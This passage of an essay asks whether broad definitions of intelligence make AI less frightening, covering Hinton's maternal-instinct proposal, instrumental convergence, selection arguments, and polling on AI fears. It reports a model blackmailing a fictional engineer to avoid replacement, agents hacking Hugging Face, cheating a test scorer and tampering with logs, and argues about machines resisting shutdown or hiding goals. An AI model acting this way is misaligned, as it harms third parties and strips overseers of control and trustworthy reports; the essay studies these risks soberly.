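Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligence, uses the broader definition of intelligence to reach the opposite conclusion. He argues that charm and persuasiveness are also the work of the brain, in reply to the common objection that intelligence isn't everything because success takes these talents too. He and Nate Soares restate the point in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, on their book's website, writing that charisma "isn't a substance produced by your kidneys". By artificial intelligence they mean an artificial version of everything that separates human brains from mouse brains, including both an engineer's skill and an orator's ability to move a crowd to tears.

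Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence already included social skills, so pluralists who insist on them are not adding something he left out. A superintelligence that met this definition would be socially skilled as well as brilliant, and better than a salesman at selling.

Social skill makes a machine more useful, and also more dangerous if it doesn't care about people. A friend who knows that a widow is lonely can comfort her, but a swindler can use the same knowledge to empty her bank account. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2025, in remarks reported by KVIA, that AI systems might one day control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. One way to control people is blackmail, which works only if you know what they are ashamed of. KVIA also reported that an AI model had tried to avoid replacement by blackmailing an engineer over an affair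 it had learned about from an email. This was a safety test, and the engineer was fictional.

The persuasion experiments support a limited version of this worry. Participants were very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI system with aims of its own might persuade the people whose job is to check it.

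On the other hand, shifting someone's view on a policy question by 13 points falls far short of getting them to act against their own interests, and most of the effect wore off. But the experiments involved only brief contact, whereas an engineer may work with the same AI system every day for a year. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

### Whether empathy would restrain its owner

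Defenders of the reassuring argument can reply that the swindler lacks real empathy, because real empathy includes concern, and someone who has it can't bring himself to rob a widow. On this view, a machine with more empathy would be safer, and a machine that only reads people well would have none.

Human beings are a good test of this reply. One can refuse to call the swindler's skill empathy, but he takes the money all the same, and the new definition leaves us without a word for what makes him good at it. Psychopathy is the usual clinical example. People with strong psychopathic traits feel little in response to other people's distress and show little concern about it, yet many of them can tell well enough what others are feeling. (Psychologists disagree about how well.)

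Someone who feels what others feel may still not help them, either. Ovsyannikova and colleagues note that health workers sometimes hold back their empathy to avoid burning out or manage their own distress. Someone who can't bear to see a patient in pain may comfort the patient or leave the room.

Genuine concern does restrain people, but mostly in how they treat those they are concerned about. A gangster may be a devoted father. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) describes caring, in the broadest sense of things mattering to someone, as "morally neutral". He writes that drug cartels care about their operation just as Médecins Sans Frontières cares about its own. He thinks that for care to be ethical, people must also accept constraints such as respecting others' autonomy and not dominating them.

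The reply is therefore right that a machine that was concerned about everyone it affected, and acted on that concern, would be much less frightening, however well it read people. But its defenders need more than this, because somebody would still have to build that concern into the machine, even if we call it a part of intelligence.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024 and is known for his pioneering work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models. In August 2025, he told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that developers should give AI something like maternal instincts. He treats care for people as a design goal but doesn't dismiss the danger. Two months earlier, he had put the chance of AI displacing and wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent.

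His reasoning, much of which Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, goes roughly as follows:

1. Any smart AI agent will soon acquire two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control.
2. People can't keep such agents submissive, because the agents will be much smarter and will find ways round the restrictions.
3. There is only one known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, which is a baby controlling its mother.
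4. Developers should therefore make AI care about people as a mother cares about her baby.

An agent that can rewrite itself could presumably remove its instinct to care for us. Hinton thinks most such agents wouldn't want to, "because they don't want us to die". A mother would refuse a pill that would end her love for her child, because she would judge it by what she cares about now and can see what would happen to the child. According to the University of Toronto's *How should we live with AI?*, Hinton also hopes that caring systems would protect us from systems that don't care.

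Hinton admits he doesn't know how to do this technically, ABC17 News reports. In November 2025 someone asked him whether work on the idea had begun, and he answered, "Not really." Balogh (2026), who quotes this exchange in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, has since tried the idea in a tiny simulated world. Balogh thinks a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother, so in the simulation one neural network brings up another.

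People in this world get thirsty and ask for water. The network has two steps to serve a request, but it also earns a reward for a task of its own, and the water is sometimes poisoned. A fixed scale gives 1 to an outcome that harms nobody, 0.2 to a request that the network fails to meet in time, and 0 to a poisoning. The network learns to grade each action by the harm that would follow even if the network did its best afterwards. A veto then excludes every action graded below 0.5, unless none would pass.

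Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. Handing over the water gets a grade of 0. Continuing with the agent's own task gets 0.2, because there would no longer be time to help safely. Replacing the water gets 1, so only this action passes the veto.

Balogh shows why concern has to work as a veto here and can't simply be one consideration among others. Imagine that the network instead multiplied each grade by what the action was worth to it. If replacing the water is worth 1 and the network's own task is worth $v$, the network would abandon the thirsty person as soon as

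$$0.2 \times v > 1 \times 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad v > 5$$

(The values 1 and $v$ are invented for this example.) The veto prevents any reward from outweighing the person's need, which a large enough reward would otherwise always do.

Balogh also proves that if neither a network's goal nor its information depends on what happens to the other person, the network will learn the same behaviour whatever counts as harm. This is almost obvious once stated, but it counts against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would become kind by itself. Real chatbots differ slightly because their developers train them partly on people's approval. This training rewards them for pleasing people, which can be mistaken for concern for a long time.

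The trained networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. However, the simulation contains only 27 kinds of situation, and Balogh's program gives the network a correct description of each one, including whether someone needs help. The network therefore has a sort of concern but no cognitive empathy. Today's language models have a good deal of cognitive empathy, but nobody has proven that they have concern. Balogh also has not established in general whether a network that could remove its veto would choose to keep it, and Hinton's proposal depends on machines choosing to keep it.

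Some critics would object even if the engineering worked. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told CNN that she respectfully disagreed with Hinton. According to a summary by Eastgate Software, a technology company, she wants AI that protects people's dignity and autonomy. The comparison with a mother and baby invites this objection because humanity in the baby's place would be safe and loved but would have lost control of almost everything. A crying baby gets its mother to feed it, but she decides where they live, what they eat and when they go to bed.

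The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "enfeeblement" for the danger that people will hand so much work to machines that they forget how to run their own civilisation. Rousse thinks people could also lose the capacity to care about things, because they would no longer have to notice what matters, commit themselves to it or settle it with one another. A good carer tries to prevent this, since caring for someone, as Gopnik stresses, includes helping them to become independent. But children can often do without their mothers by the age of 20, whereas people might never catch up with machines that keep improving.

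Mothers also favour their own children. An AI system that faithfully copied this instinct might protect its owner's interests against everyone else's, or one country's against another's. If Hinton's caring systems are to defend us against uncaring ones, they will need to be at least as powerful, and their developers will have to decide whom the systems should care for.

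## Survival and reproduction as forms of intelligence

Hinton assumes that any smart AI agent will soon try to stay alive. The neuroscientist Daeyeol Lee includes survival and reproduction in his definition of intelligence, and concludes that today's AI isn't truly intelligent. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador separate intelligence from the will to survive, and conclude that intelligent machines won't try to take over. Both conclusions sound reassuring, but Lee's is mainly about what the word "intelligence" means, whereas LeCun and Zador are predicting what machines will do.

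### Lee's definition

Lee defines intelligence as "the ability of life to solve complex problems in a variety of environments" for the sake of its own replication. The Next Web's *AI must have its own goals to be truly intelligent* (2021), a review of his book *Birth of Intelligence*, explains that bacteria and trees count as intelligent under this definition. A bacterium that moves towards food is solving a problem, although its genes fix the response in advance. Animals with brains are more intelligent because they can learn within a lifetime what would take evolution many generations to build in.

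Lee therefore counts one form of life as more intelligent than another if it replicates itself by solving more complex problems in a wider range of environments. This gives him a partial answer to the objection that a concept covering every organism is empty. It also makes him an odd ally for pluralists, because he replaces the usual scale of intelligence with another one.

Lee doesn't count today's AI as intelligent, however well it plays chess, because people choose the problems it solves. He calls it a surrogate of human intelligence. To be truly intelligent, he writes, AI "must have its own goals" and look for solutions for its own sake.

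Besides defining intelligence, Lee predicts that people will keep control of AI as long as computers do not physically reproduce themselves. He draws an analogy with the brain, which he thinks is an agent of the genes, much as an employee is an agent of a firm, because it can't replicate itself.

The comparison isn't very comforting. Brains often chase rewards that do nothing for the genes, as addicts do, and people who use contraception deliberately defeat their genes' "purpose". Brains could do this without first learning to copy themselves. Lee replies that evolution eliminates brains whose choices prevent their genes from replicating. But that takes generations, and people who lost control of a machine might not have that much time.

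### Intelligence without the drive to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), LeCun and Zador define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. Intelligence provides the means but does not determine the goal. They compare it to horns, which help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. They argue that we came to associate intelligence with dominance because it helped our ancestors, who were often violent primates, gain rank and have offspring. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection and had no need of a survival instinct, so in their view people can set the systems' goals.

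LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and some of their evidence comes from other clever animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are mostly solitary, and the females don't seek dominance.

If a program started copying itself from one computer to another and preventing anyone from deleting it, LeCun and Zador's prediction about how AI behaves would be wrong. Lee might have to call the program intelligent, but he could keep his theory. If a program helped a criminal empty bank accounts, Lee would not call it intelligent, because it has no goals of its own, but the money would still be gone. We therefore can't use his definition to decide whether to fear a machine.

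The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2015) makes a similar but conditional prediction in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*. He writes that people project "primate dominance dramas" onto machines that have hardly any motivation and can do very little, and he compares these machines to Buddhas, free from desire. He adds that it would be insane to turn them into strongly motivated systems that can act. AI companies have since built agents that use tools to pursue goals over many steps, which goes some way towards what he warned against.

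### The robot that fetches the coffee

The reply from instrumental convergence is that machines with no survival instinct may still have a reason to survive, because surviving helps them achieve their goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) repeats Stuart Russell's version, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich) quotes the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 that AI systems will have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless their designers deliberately build them without one. Omohundro and Bostrom both expect machines to seek resources for the same reason.

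Step by step, the argument is:

1. Somebody gives a robot the goal of fetching coffee.
2. The robot can predict what will happen if someone switches it off on the way.
3. In that case it won't deliver the coffee.
4. So, judged by its goal alone, a plan that keeps it running is better than one that doesn't.
5. Nothing here depends on coffee. The same holds for almost any goal that a machine has to act to achieve.

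This doesn't require the robot to fear death or have ancestors that fought for mates. It also starts from LeCun and Zador's own claim that intelligence serves a goal.

But the reason may be weak. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 point to the robot, there is a 20 percent chance that someone will switch the robot off first, and it will otherwise succeed. Disabling the switch raises the expected value from 0.8 to 1, a gain of 0.2. The robot will therefore disable the switch if it counts disobedience as a loss of 0.1, but not if it counts it as a loss of 0.5. Once it has delivered the coffee, this goal gives it no reason to keep running.

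### Useful to have, but not worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful to a machine to what it will do. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him with many of his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he might fail. Similarly, if a machine's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would just delay it.

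He tests the claim mathematically with an imaginary superintelligence called Sia. Because we know nothing about Sia's desires, he treats them as a random draw from all possible desires. Given any two options, she is then equally likely to prefer either. With more options, or several decisions in a row, some choices become more likely than others. Sia tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance and choices that give her more options later. In many decisions, she also tends to keep her current desires.

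Gallow finds no general bias towards staying alive, and he uses Russian roulette to show why. At each turn, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play and run a one-in-six risk of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. If the game has at most ten turns, she has eleven plans, since she can stop at any of the ten turns or never stop. Ten of the eleven begin with her playing. If each plan is equally likely, she has about a 91 percent chance of playing at least once, even though the safe option would certainly keep her alive.

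The example is clever, but it assumes we know nothing about what Sia wants, so she is as likely to prefer being dead after the fourth turn as any other result. Companies train AI systems to finish jobs, and a system that is shut down early fails at most of them. Gallow grants that one might expect a trained system to want what its developers trained it to do, but he sets this aside because he is testing Bostrom's argument, which assumes we don't know what the system wants. His objection works well against that argument but less well against the coffee robot example, because we know that robot's goal. The milk robot's goal also gives it a reason to stay switched on until it has delivered the milk, but not to take over the dairy.

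Sia's tendency to keep her desires also matters here, because developers may want to switch a system off in order to change it. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can keep her desires and choose between two prizes, or accept new desires that will make her take the first prize. Two of the three possible outcomes therefore involve keeping her desires. If the values she places on the three outcomes are independent random draws from the same distribution, there is a two-in-three chance that the best outcome is one of those two. Gallow accepts that this may make her unwilling to let people shut her down to change her. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject even this limited conclusion in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

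Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". If you ask him for a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he probably won't say either. Sia might likewise be very unlikely to exterminate humanity, even if she were somewhat more likely to do that than to take up gardening.

### How much power, and at what price

Tarsney partly answers Gallow by defining power as the range of results an agent can bring about. If one option lets an agent do everything another would and more, the first is at least as good whatever the agent's goal. Staying on is therefore at least as good for a machine as being switched off now, provided that it can still switch itself off later and waiting has no disadvantage.

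Tarsney admits that most real choices open some possibilities and close others. He also proves that no complete ranking of options by power will predict what an agent with unknown goals prefers. An agent that is happy with nearly anything mostly wants protection from a few disasters, while one that is hard to please wants the power to bring about the few results it likes.

The prediction is more reliable when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, since being able to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be relatively uninformative in a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power carries risks and other downsides. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. For example, if several friends would each accept any pizza topping another suggested, each has complete power over the pizza.

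The most recent objection concerns how strongly a machine would want power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that he hopes to receive his salary every month but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it. Hardly anyone wants to rule the world. To show that a machine would disempower humanity, one has to show that it would want power enough to do such harm, which means that it cares far too little about everything else. Thorstad finds the usual arguments for this unconvincing.

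Russell gives an example of a machine that cares too little. Asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it gives every living person tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad described the same goal to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and asked whether it would infect everyone to speed up its research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could explain what was wrong with the plan. The answer is weaker evidence of how a system would behave with tools, a target and several days to reach it.

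### Whether competition breeds selfish machines

Machines could also come to seek survival through natural selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, challenges LeCun and Zador's premise that AI escapes selection. He argues that selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. Selection needs a population whose members differ in ways that affect how widely they spread, and whose successors resemble them. Companies that copy and modify one another's most successful AI systems can meet these conditions without any biology.

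Hendrycks imagines that most companies tell their AI agents not to break the law, while some less responsible ones tell theirs not to get *caught* breaking it. The weaker rule leaves an agent with more options, so it will sometimes do better, and rivals will copy it. Suppose that 1 percent of agents follow the weaker rule at first and that they spread 10 percent faster than the others in each generation. If $p_n$ is their share after $n$ generations, then

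$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{0.01}{0.99}\times 1.1^n$$

These agents are in the majority after 49 generations, although nobody planned it. (The numbers are invented, but Hendrycks does expect generations of AI to pass very quickly.)

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with colleagues, uses "selfish" for traits that increase AI's influence at people's expense. An AI system that helps people build a more intelligent but less understandable successor has behaved selfishly in this sense, even if it wants nothing for itself, because people now have less control. Hendrycks also expects many systems to develop self-preservation because, like the coffee robot, they can reach their goals only if they keep functioning.

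Boudry and Friederich reply that AI development is more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive animals from reproducing. Dog breeding also meets the three conditions for natural selection, but it has the opposite result because people decide which dogs reproduce. People also decide which AI systems to copy, sell or withdraw.

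In the invented example, suppose inspectors withdraw a fraction $d$ of the rule-breaking agents in each generation. Their growth factor then falls from 1.1 to $1.1 \times (1-d)$. If inspectors withdraw more than about 9 percent each generation, the factor drops below 1 and these agents become rarer, so competition alone doesn't determine whether they spread.

Boudry and Friederich point out that aviation became much safer in a competitive market, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. But airline passengers are themselves at risk in a crash, whereas a company that buys a ruthless sales agent may profit while other people suffer the harm. Such a company won't drive the agent off the market by refusing to buy it. Inspectors also can't withdraw an agent if they fail to detect its harmful behaviour, which favours agents that hide their behaviour well.

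Boudry and Friederich reply to this last point that an AI system would have to be selfish already before it hid its selfishness, so the argument may be circular. They also see no compelling reason to expect deception to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. The charge of circularity is less convincing because they deliberately leave instrumental convergence out of their paper. An agent that only wants to keep its current goal, whatever it is, could have a reason to hide that goal from someone who would change it. The two routes to survival-seeking could therefore reinforce each other.

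They accept that domesticated AI could be dangerous. Breeders have produced vicious dogs on purpose, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. They also agree with Hendrycks about AI that goes "feral", meaning it copies itself without human supervision and competes with other AI for computing power and money. Blind selection could then favour systems that fight to survive and resist being switched off. Like Lee, though for a different reason, they think a great deal depends on whether people control how machines reproduce.

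### What machines have done so far

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models have the abilities they would need to copy themselves. AISI tested five models on a set of 86 tasks and found that they posed no credible threat of self-replication, but that they succeeded at many of the tasks and were improving rapidly. They had difficulty with the identity checks that some services require. AISI also says that success on every task wouldn't guarantee that a model could copy itself.

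AISI's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes self-replication among the skills it tracks. It also found that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40 percent of the time, compared with under 5 percent in late 2023. *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, by the trade association techUK, relays the warning that in controlled settings models show more of the abilities needed to replicate across the internet, but are unlikely to succeed in real conditions. That assessment may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

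These results measure whether a model can copy itself when someone sets it the task. A model that can may never try to otherwise, so the results are little evidence for or against LeCun and Zador's prediction. They matter more for Boudry and Friederich's exception, since a model must be able to replicate before it can go feral.

The blackmail test that KVIA reported is closer to evidence of survival-seeking, because the model threatened a fictional engineer to avoid replacement. But one result can't show whether the model was protecting a goal, imitating stories about threatened machines, or doing something else.

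In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating why. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seem to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. In a post about the report with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board. They soon found a way to cheat on the test, then worked together for days to make the scorer accept the results, and tried to tamper with logs.

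The motive METR describes was a better score, not survival or dominance. In that respect, the incident fits LeCun and Zador's view of machines. It fits much less well with their reassurance that even in the worst case robots would remain under our command, because these agents attacked a real company when nobody had asked them to. The agents were also domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, since people controlled which models to train, copy and run. The incident resembles instrumental convergence in that the agents used a harmful means to reach an end that sounded harmless, although the means was getting information about a scorer rather than staying switched on.

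### Whether harm needs a survival drive

The agents at Hugging Face caused harm without any apparent drive to survive. Russell's cancer machine could kill a great many people without such a drive, because a badly chosen goal and the means to pursue it are enough. A machine could also kill without one by doing exactly what a murderer asks.

A survival drive would make a difference once a system has started causing harm. If the system lets people switch it off, they can limit the damage once they notice it, though that may be too late for some victims. If it resists, or has already copied itself elsewhere, the harm may continue. People who fear losing control permanently therefore have more reason to care about survival-seeking than people who fear accidents or misuse.

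A machine can survive because people won't switch it off. Hendrycks imagines AI systems deliberately making themselves essential to power grids and financial systems. But a company could also connect them to a grid for its own convenience and find, years later, that it can't run the grid without them.

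## Whether the fear comes from loss of rank, and whether redefinition eases it

Even a machine with no wish to survive or rule could make people feel outranked. In *The Problem with Intelligence*, the philosopher Stephen Cave (2020) thinks people in the West have a particular reason to feel this way. For centuries, powerful people claimed that their superior minds gave them a right to rule, and anyone who grows up with that idea may expect a superior machine to rule them. If this explains the fear, people could lose much of it by giving up the idea, even if the machines stayed the same.

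### How intellect became a claim to rule

Cave asks what people have used the concept of intelligence for, rather than what intelligence is. He starts with Plato's radical proposal that philosophers should rule the ideal state because they learn quickly, remember well and love truth. Plato's pupil Aristotle used a similar idea to defend his own society. In the *Politics*, he argued that people who possess reason are born to rule and others are born to obey. He thought that men who work with their minds have more reason than men who work with their bodies, that men have more than women, and that humans have more than animals. He also thought that someone without reason is "a slave by nature" and is better off with a master.

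This view was far from dominant over the next two thousand years. Christians valued piety above cleverness, and kings claimed to rule by inheritance or the will of God. Europeans took up Aristotle's argument again from the seventeenth century, and Cave thinks the main reasons were political. Republicans wanted to replace hereditary rulers with what Thomas Jefferson called "a natural aristocracy" of virtue and talent. Colonial powers needed to justify conquest and slavery. They could claim that the people they conquered had weaker minds and were unfit to govern themselves, and that taking their land could even be a duty.

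Scientists then looked for measurements to support the ranking. They measured skulls but gave up by the mid-nineteenth century because the evidence was against them. Francis Galton, who invented the word "eugenics", argued in 1869 that mental ability was hereditary and determined who succeeded in life. American psychologists later turned Binet's test for children with learning problems into a way of ranking everybody. Lewis Terman of Stanford published his version in 1916 and predicted that such tests would reveal "enormously significant racial differences".

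Cave writes in the 2017 essay *Intelligence* that calling someone intelligent or unintelligent "is always also a judgment on what they are permitted to do". During the First World War, psychologists tested 1.75 million US Army recruits. Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results in a 1923 book that placed "Nordic" people at one extreme of American intelligence and black Americans at the other. His work contributed to stricter immigration laws, which kept many Jews out of the United States just as the Nazis were gaining power. Brigham later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial difference was baseless.

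His explanation of the fear of AI follows from this history:

1. People in power justified their rule by claiming superior intellect.
2. Their culture came to treat it as natural that the more intelligent rule and the less intelligent serve.
3. Engineers now say that they will build machines more intelligent than any person.
4. So people from that culture expect the machines to become their masters.

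Cave finds the expectation in fiction, from Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", to the *Terminator* films. He takes no side in the dispute about general intelligence, because the racist use of intelligence tests doesn't discredit the whole science. He thinks it would be "quixotic" to propose dropping the word "intelligence", but he wants people who write about AI to notice the value judgement that comes with it.

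### A fear with a bad history can still be correct

Cave says that this history makes the fear "easier to understand". He doesn't say that it makes the fear unfounded, and it couldn't. If a woman is afraid of dogs because her grandmother told her horrible stories about them, the stories explain her fear, but they don't show whether the dog next door bites. Anyone who wants to use Cave's account to dismiss fear of AI would also have to answer the other reasons for that fear, such as the coffee robot's reason to stay switched on, which doesn't depend on Aristotle's ideas.

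Aristotle claimed that superior minds have a *right* to rule, whereas people who warn about losing control of AI claim only that superior machines might be *able* to. Boudry and Friederich point out that humans dominate many animals that are stronger and faster than we are. Our control of cattle does not depend on their accepting that we have a right to it, so people who reject Aristotle's claim could still lose control of a machine.

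Cave's history contains this distinction. European powers used their superior technology both to conquer and to justify conquest. The conquered could reject the justification, but that didn't protect them from attack. One could even draw the opposite lesson, that it is sensible to worry about any newcomer with a technical advantage, because groups with such an advantage have often treated others terribly. The colonists wanted land and labour, and whether the lesson carries over to machines depends on what the machines would be trying to do.

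Cave's account is more useful against the idea that a smarter machine would *deserve* to be in charge, or that people would deserve less once it existed. This view is Aristotle's, and most people already reject it when comparing humans. Killing someone with a severe learning disability is murder, just as killing a professor is. Intelligence alone, however great, gives a machine no authority over anyone. Accepting this doesn't require pluralism, because someone who believes in a single scale of intelligence can also believe that ranking high on it gives no right to rule.

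### Unfamiliar minds and "superhuman" machines

The biologist Michael Levin, in *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI*, traces the fear to insecurity. He studies what he calls diverse intelligence, meaning minds in unfamiliar bodies, which he thinks might include cells, organs, robots, and hybrids of living tissue and machinery. People used to decide how to treat a creature based on its appearance, material and origin. Levin thinks these criteria no longer work, and that people cling to a sharp line between themselves and machines because they are unsure of their own worth. He describes their unspoken thought as "My intelligence isn't worth as much if too many others might have it too."

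In the film *Ex Machina*, a man cuts himself to check whether he is a robot. Levin asks why the answer should matter so much. If the man found gears under his skin, he could conclude that gears can form a real mind, since he has one.

Levin's main evidence is that many readers disliked an earlier essay of his, which placed living things and AI in the same space of possible minds. He doubts that anyone consciously has the thought he attributes to them, which makes his explanation hard to test. Perhaps some of those readers thought he was wrong about cells. He also doesn't discuss losing control of AI, which people can worry about even if they respect its mind.

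His argument applies better to the fear of no longer being special. If a person's worth doesn't depend on being cleverer than others, one more clever mind doesn't reduce it. But people also compete for limited things such as jobs, and a firm that needs two accountants won't hire a third even if there is enough compassion for everyone.

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to calling AI "superhuman". At a conference in September 2023, she challenged the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio about his warnings of "superhuman" AI, meaning AI that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks. Vallor says the word means "human, but more so". Superman qualifies because he loves, grieves and doubts as people do, only more intensely. Nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for running faster than we can. In her view, today's AI feels nothing, so calling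 it superhuman implies that a human being is just a slower machine for completing tasks.

Vallor worries about how this affects the way people are treated. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which leaves out activities such as playing with your child. She writes that throughout the industrial age, those who profited from workers' output have tried to make people see themselves as inefficient machines, to be replaced when better ones arrive. *The AI Mirror*, a review of her book in Stanford Social Innovation Review, quotes her prediction that we will keep hearing that humans are "less valuable than our AI mirrors".

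This is a good reason to be careful with the word, but it does not reduce the other dangers. Vallor agrees with Bengio that it is dangerous to put unreliable AI in charge of critical infrastructure and defence systems. She thinks he can make that case without calling AI superhuman.

### Who is afraid, and of what

If fear of AI came mainly from losing rank, people with the most rank should be the most afraid. Cave suggests something like this about superintelligence. He quotes the researcher Kate Crawford's 2016 remark that the loudest voices debating its dangers were "affluent white men". He argues that they have the most to lose because their claim to superior intelligence has justified their position for centuries. Others might be less concerned, since they already live under people who claim to be superior.

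In the United States, however, Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports that women are more sceptical than men about AI, including how it will affect their own lives. They can't simply be unfamiliar with it, since 47 percent of women and 50 percent of men now use chatbots, though men are more likely to use them every day. Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) shows the same difference in expectations for the next 20 years. Peck's *Women don't like AI. They have reasons* (2026) reports another survey in which women were far more negative than men.

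These results count against the simplest version of the rank explanation. They don't refute Crawford, who was describing the people who spoke loudest, and those people aren't necessarily the most frightened. They don't quite refute Cave either, because his claim is about superintelligence. He expects other kinds of AI to do most harm to people who are already marginalised, so those people have their own reasons to dislike it. To test Cave's claim, a pollster would have to ask about superintelligence separately and compare the answers by sex, race and income.

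Education gives the rank explanation some support. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* describes a survey of 51,993 Americans that YouGov carried out in late 2025 for Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Worry about AI taking jobs rose with education. Fear that AI would make people unable to think for themselves was highest among people in arts, design and education, at 61 percent, compared with 39 percent among construction workers. So people whose standing depends on thinking seem more worried. But their work is also the work a chatbot can most easily do, so their worry could be about their salaries rather than their rank. Education is also only a rough guide to income.

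Comparing countries doesn't settle the matter either. Half of American adults said in June 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries that Pew studied (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). Cave notes that Americans have tied intelligence to race especially closely, so he would expect high concern in the United States. But countries differ in many other ways, such as how well they look after people who lose their jobs.

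Most of the reasons people give for fearing AI have little to do with being ruled by it. In the Anthropic survey, 64 percent worried about job losses, 56 percent about losing the ability to think for themselves and 52 percent about misinformation. A rogue AI that destroys civilisation came last, at 27 percent, though that figure may have risen since, because the survey was done before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports on a Chapman University survey in which Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change.

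Concern about AI, and about jobs in particular, is growing. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026. In the same survey, 71 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades. Fewer people worry about their own jobs. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reports that 27 percent of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

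These surveys don't separate the fear of losing income from the fear of losing standing. A survey could do so by asking people whether they would still mind losing their job to AI if their salary were guaranteed for life. Those who said no would be worried about money, and a pluralist account of intelligence wouldn't ease that fear.

### Moving the goalposts

People who feel demoted may not tell a pollster, or may not know it themselves, so psychologists have looked for indirect signs. According to social identity theory, people define themselves partly by the groups they belong to and compare those groups with others. A group that loses one comparison may give more value to traits on which it still leads, a response psychologists call social creativity. For example, a school that always loses at football may become very proud of its choir.

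Cha and colleagues applied this idea to machines in *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness* (2020). In their preliminary study, the defeat of a human Go champion by the program AlphaGo threatened people's view of humanity as rational and refined. Cha and colleagues expected people to compensate by valuing other human attributes. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, cite this work as evidence that people often treat traits that machines lack, such as emotionality, as more fundamental to being human.

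The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin also became interested because of AlphaGo. They noticed that people who discussed its victories soon turned to what AI couldn't yet do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) explains how they ran five studies with 5,111 people in total.

Santoro and Monin first listed 20 human attributes. They thought people share ten of these with AI, such as using logic, using language, remembering things and recognising faces. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral, having relationships and feeling love. About 200 people then rated how capable humans and AI were of each. They rated humans higher on all 20, but only slightly on the shared attributes and by a lot on the distinctive ones.

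In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 traits is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctive traits. Santoro and Monin call this the AI Effect. In further experiments, they tested other explanations, such as participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Telling people that AI was improving was enough to produce the effect.

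Contrary to one of Santoro and Monin's predictions, people did not call logic and language less essential to being human once machines had them.

People who hear about AI shift towards a broader view of what matters in a human being, even without being taught pluralism. Some of the appeal of broader definitions of intelligence may therefore come from a wish to stay ahead of machines. That doesn't make the definitions wrong, just as explaining why people fear AI doesn't show that the fear is unfounded.

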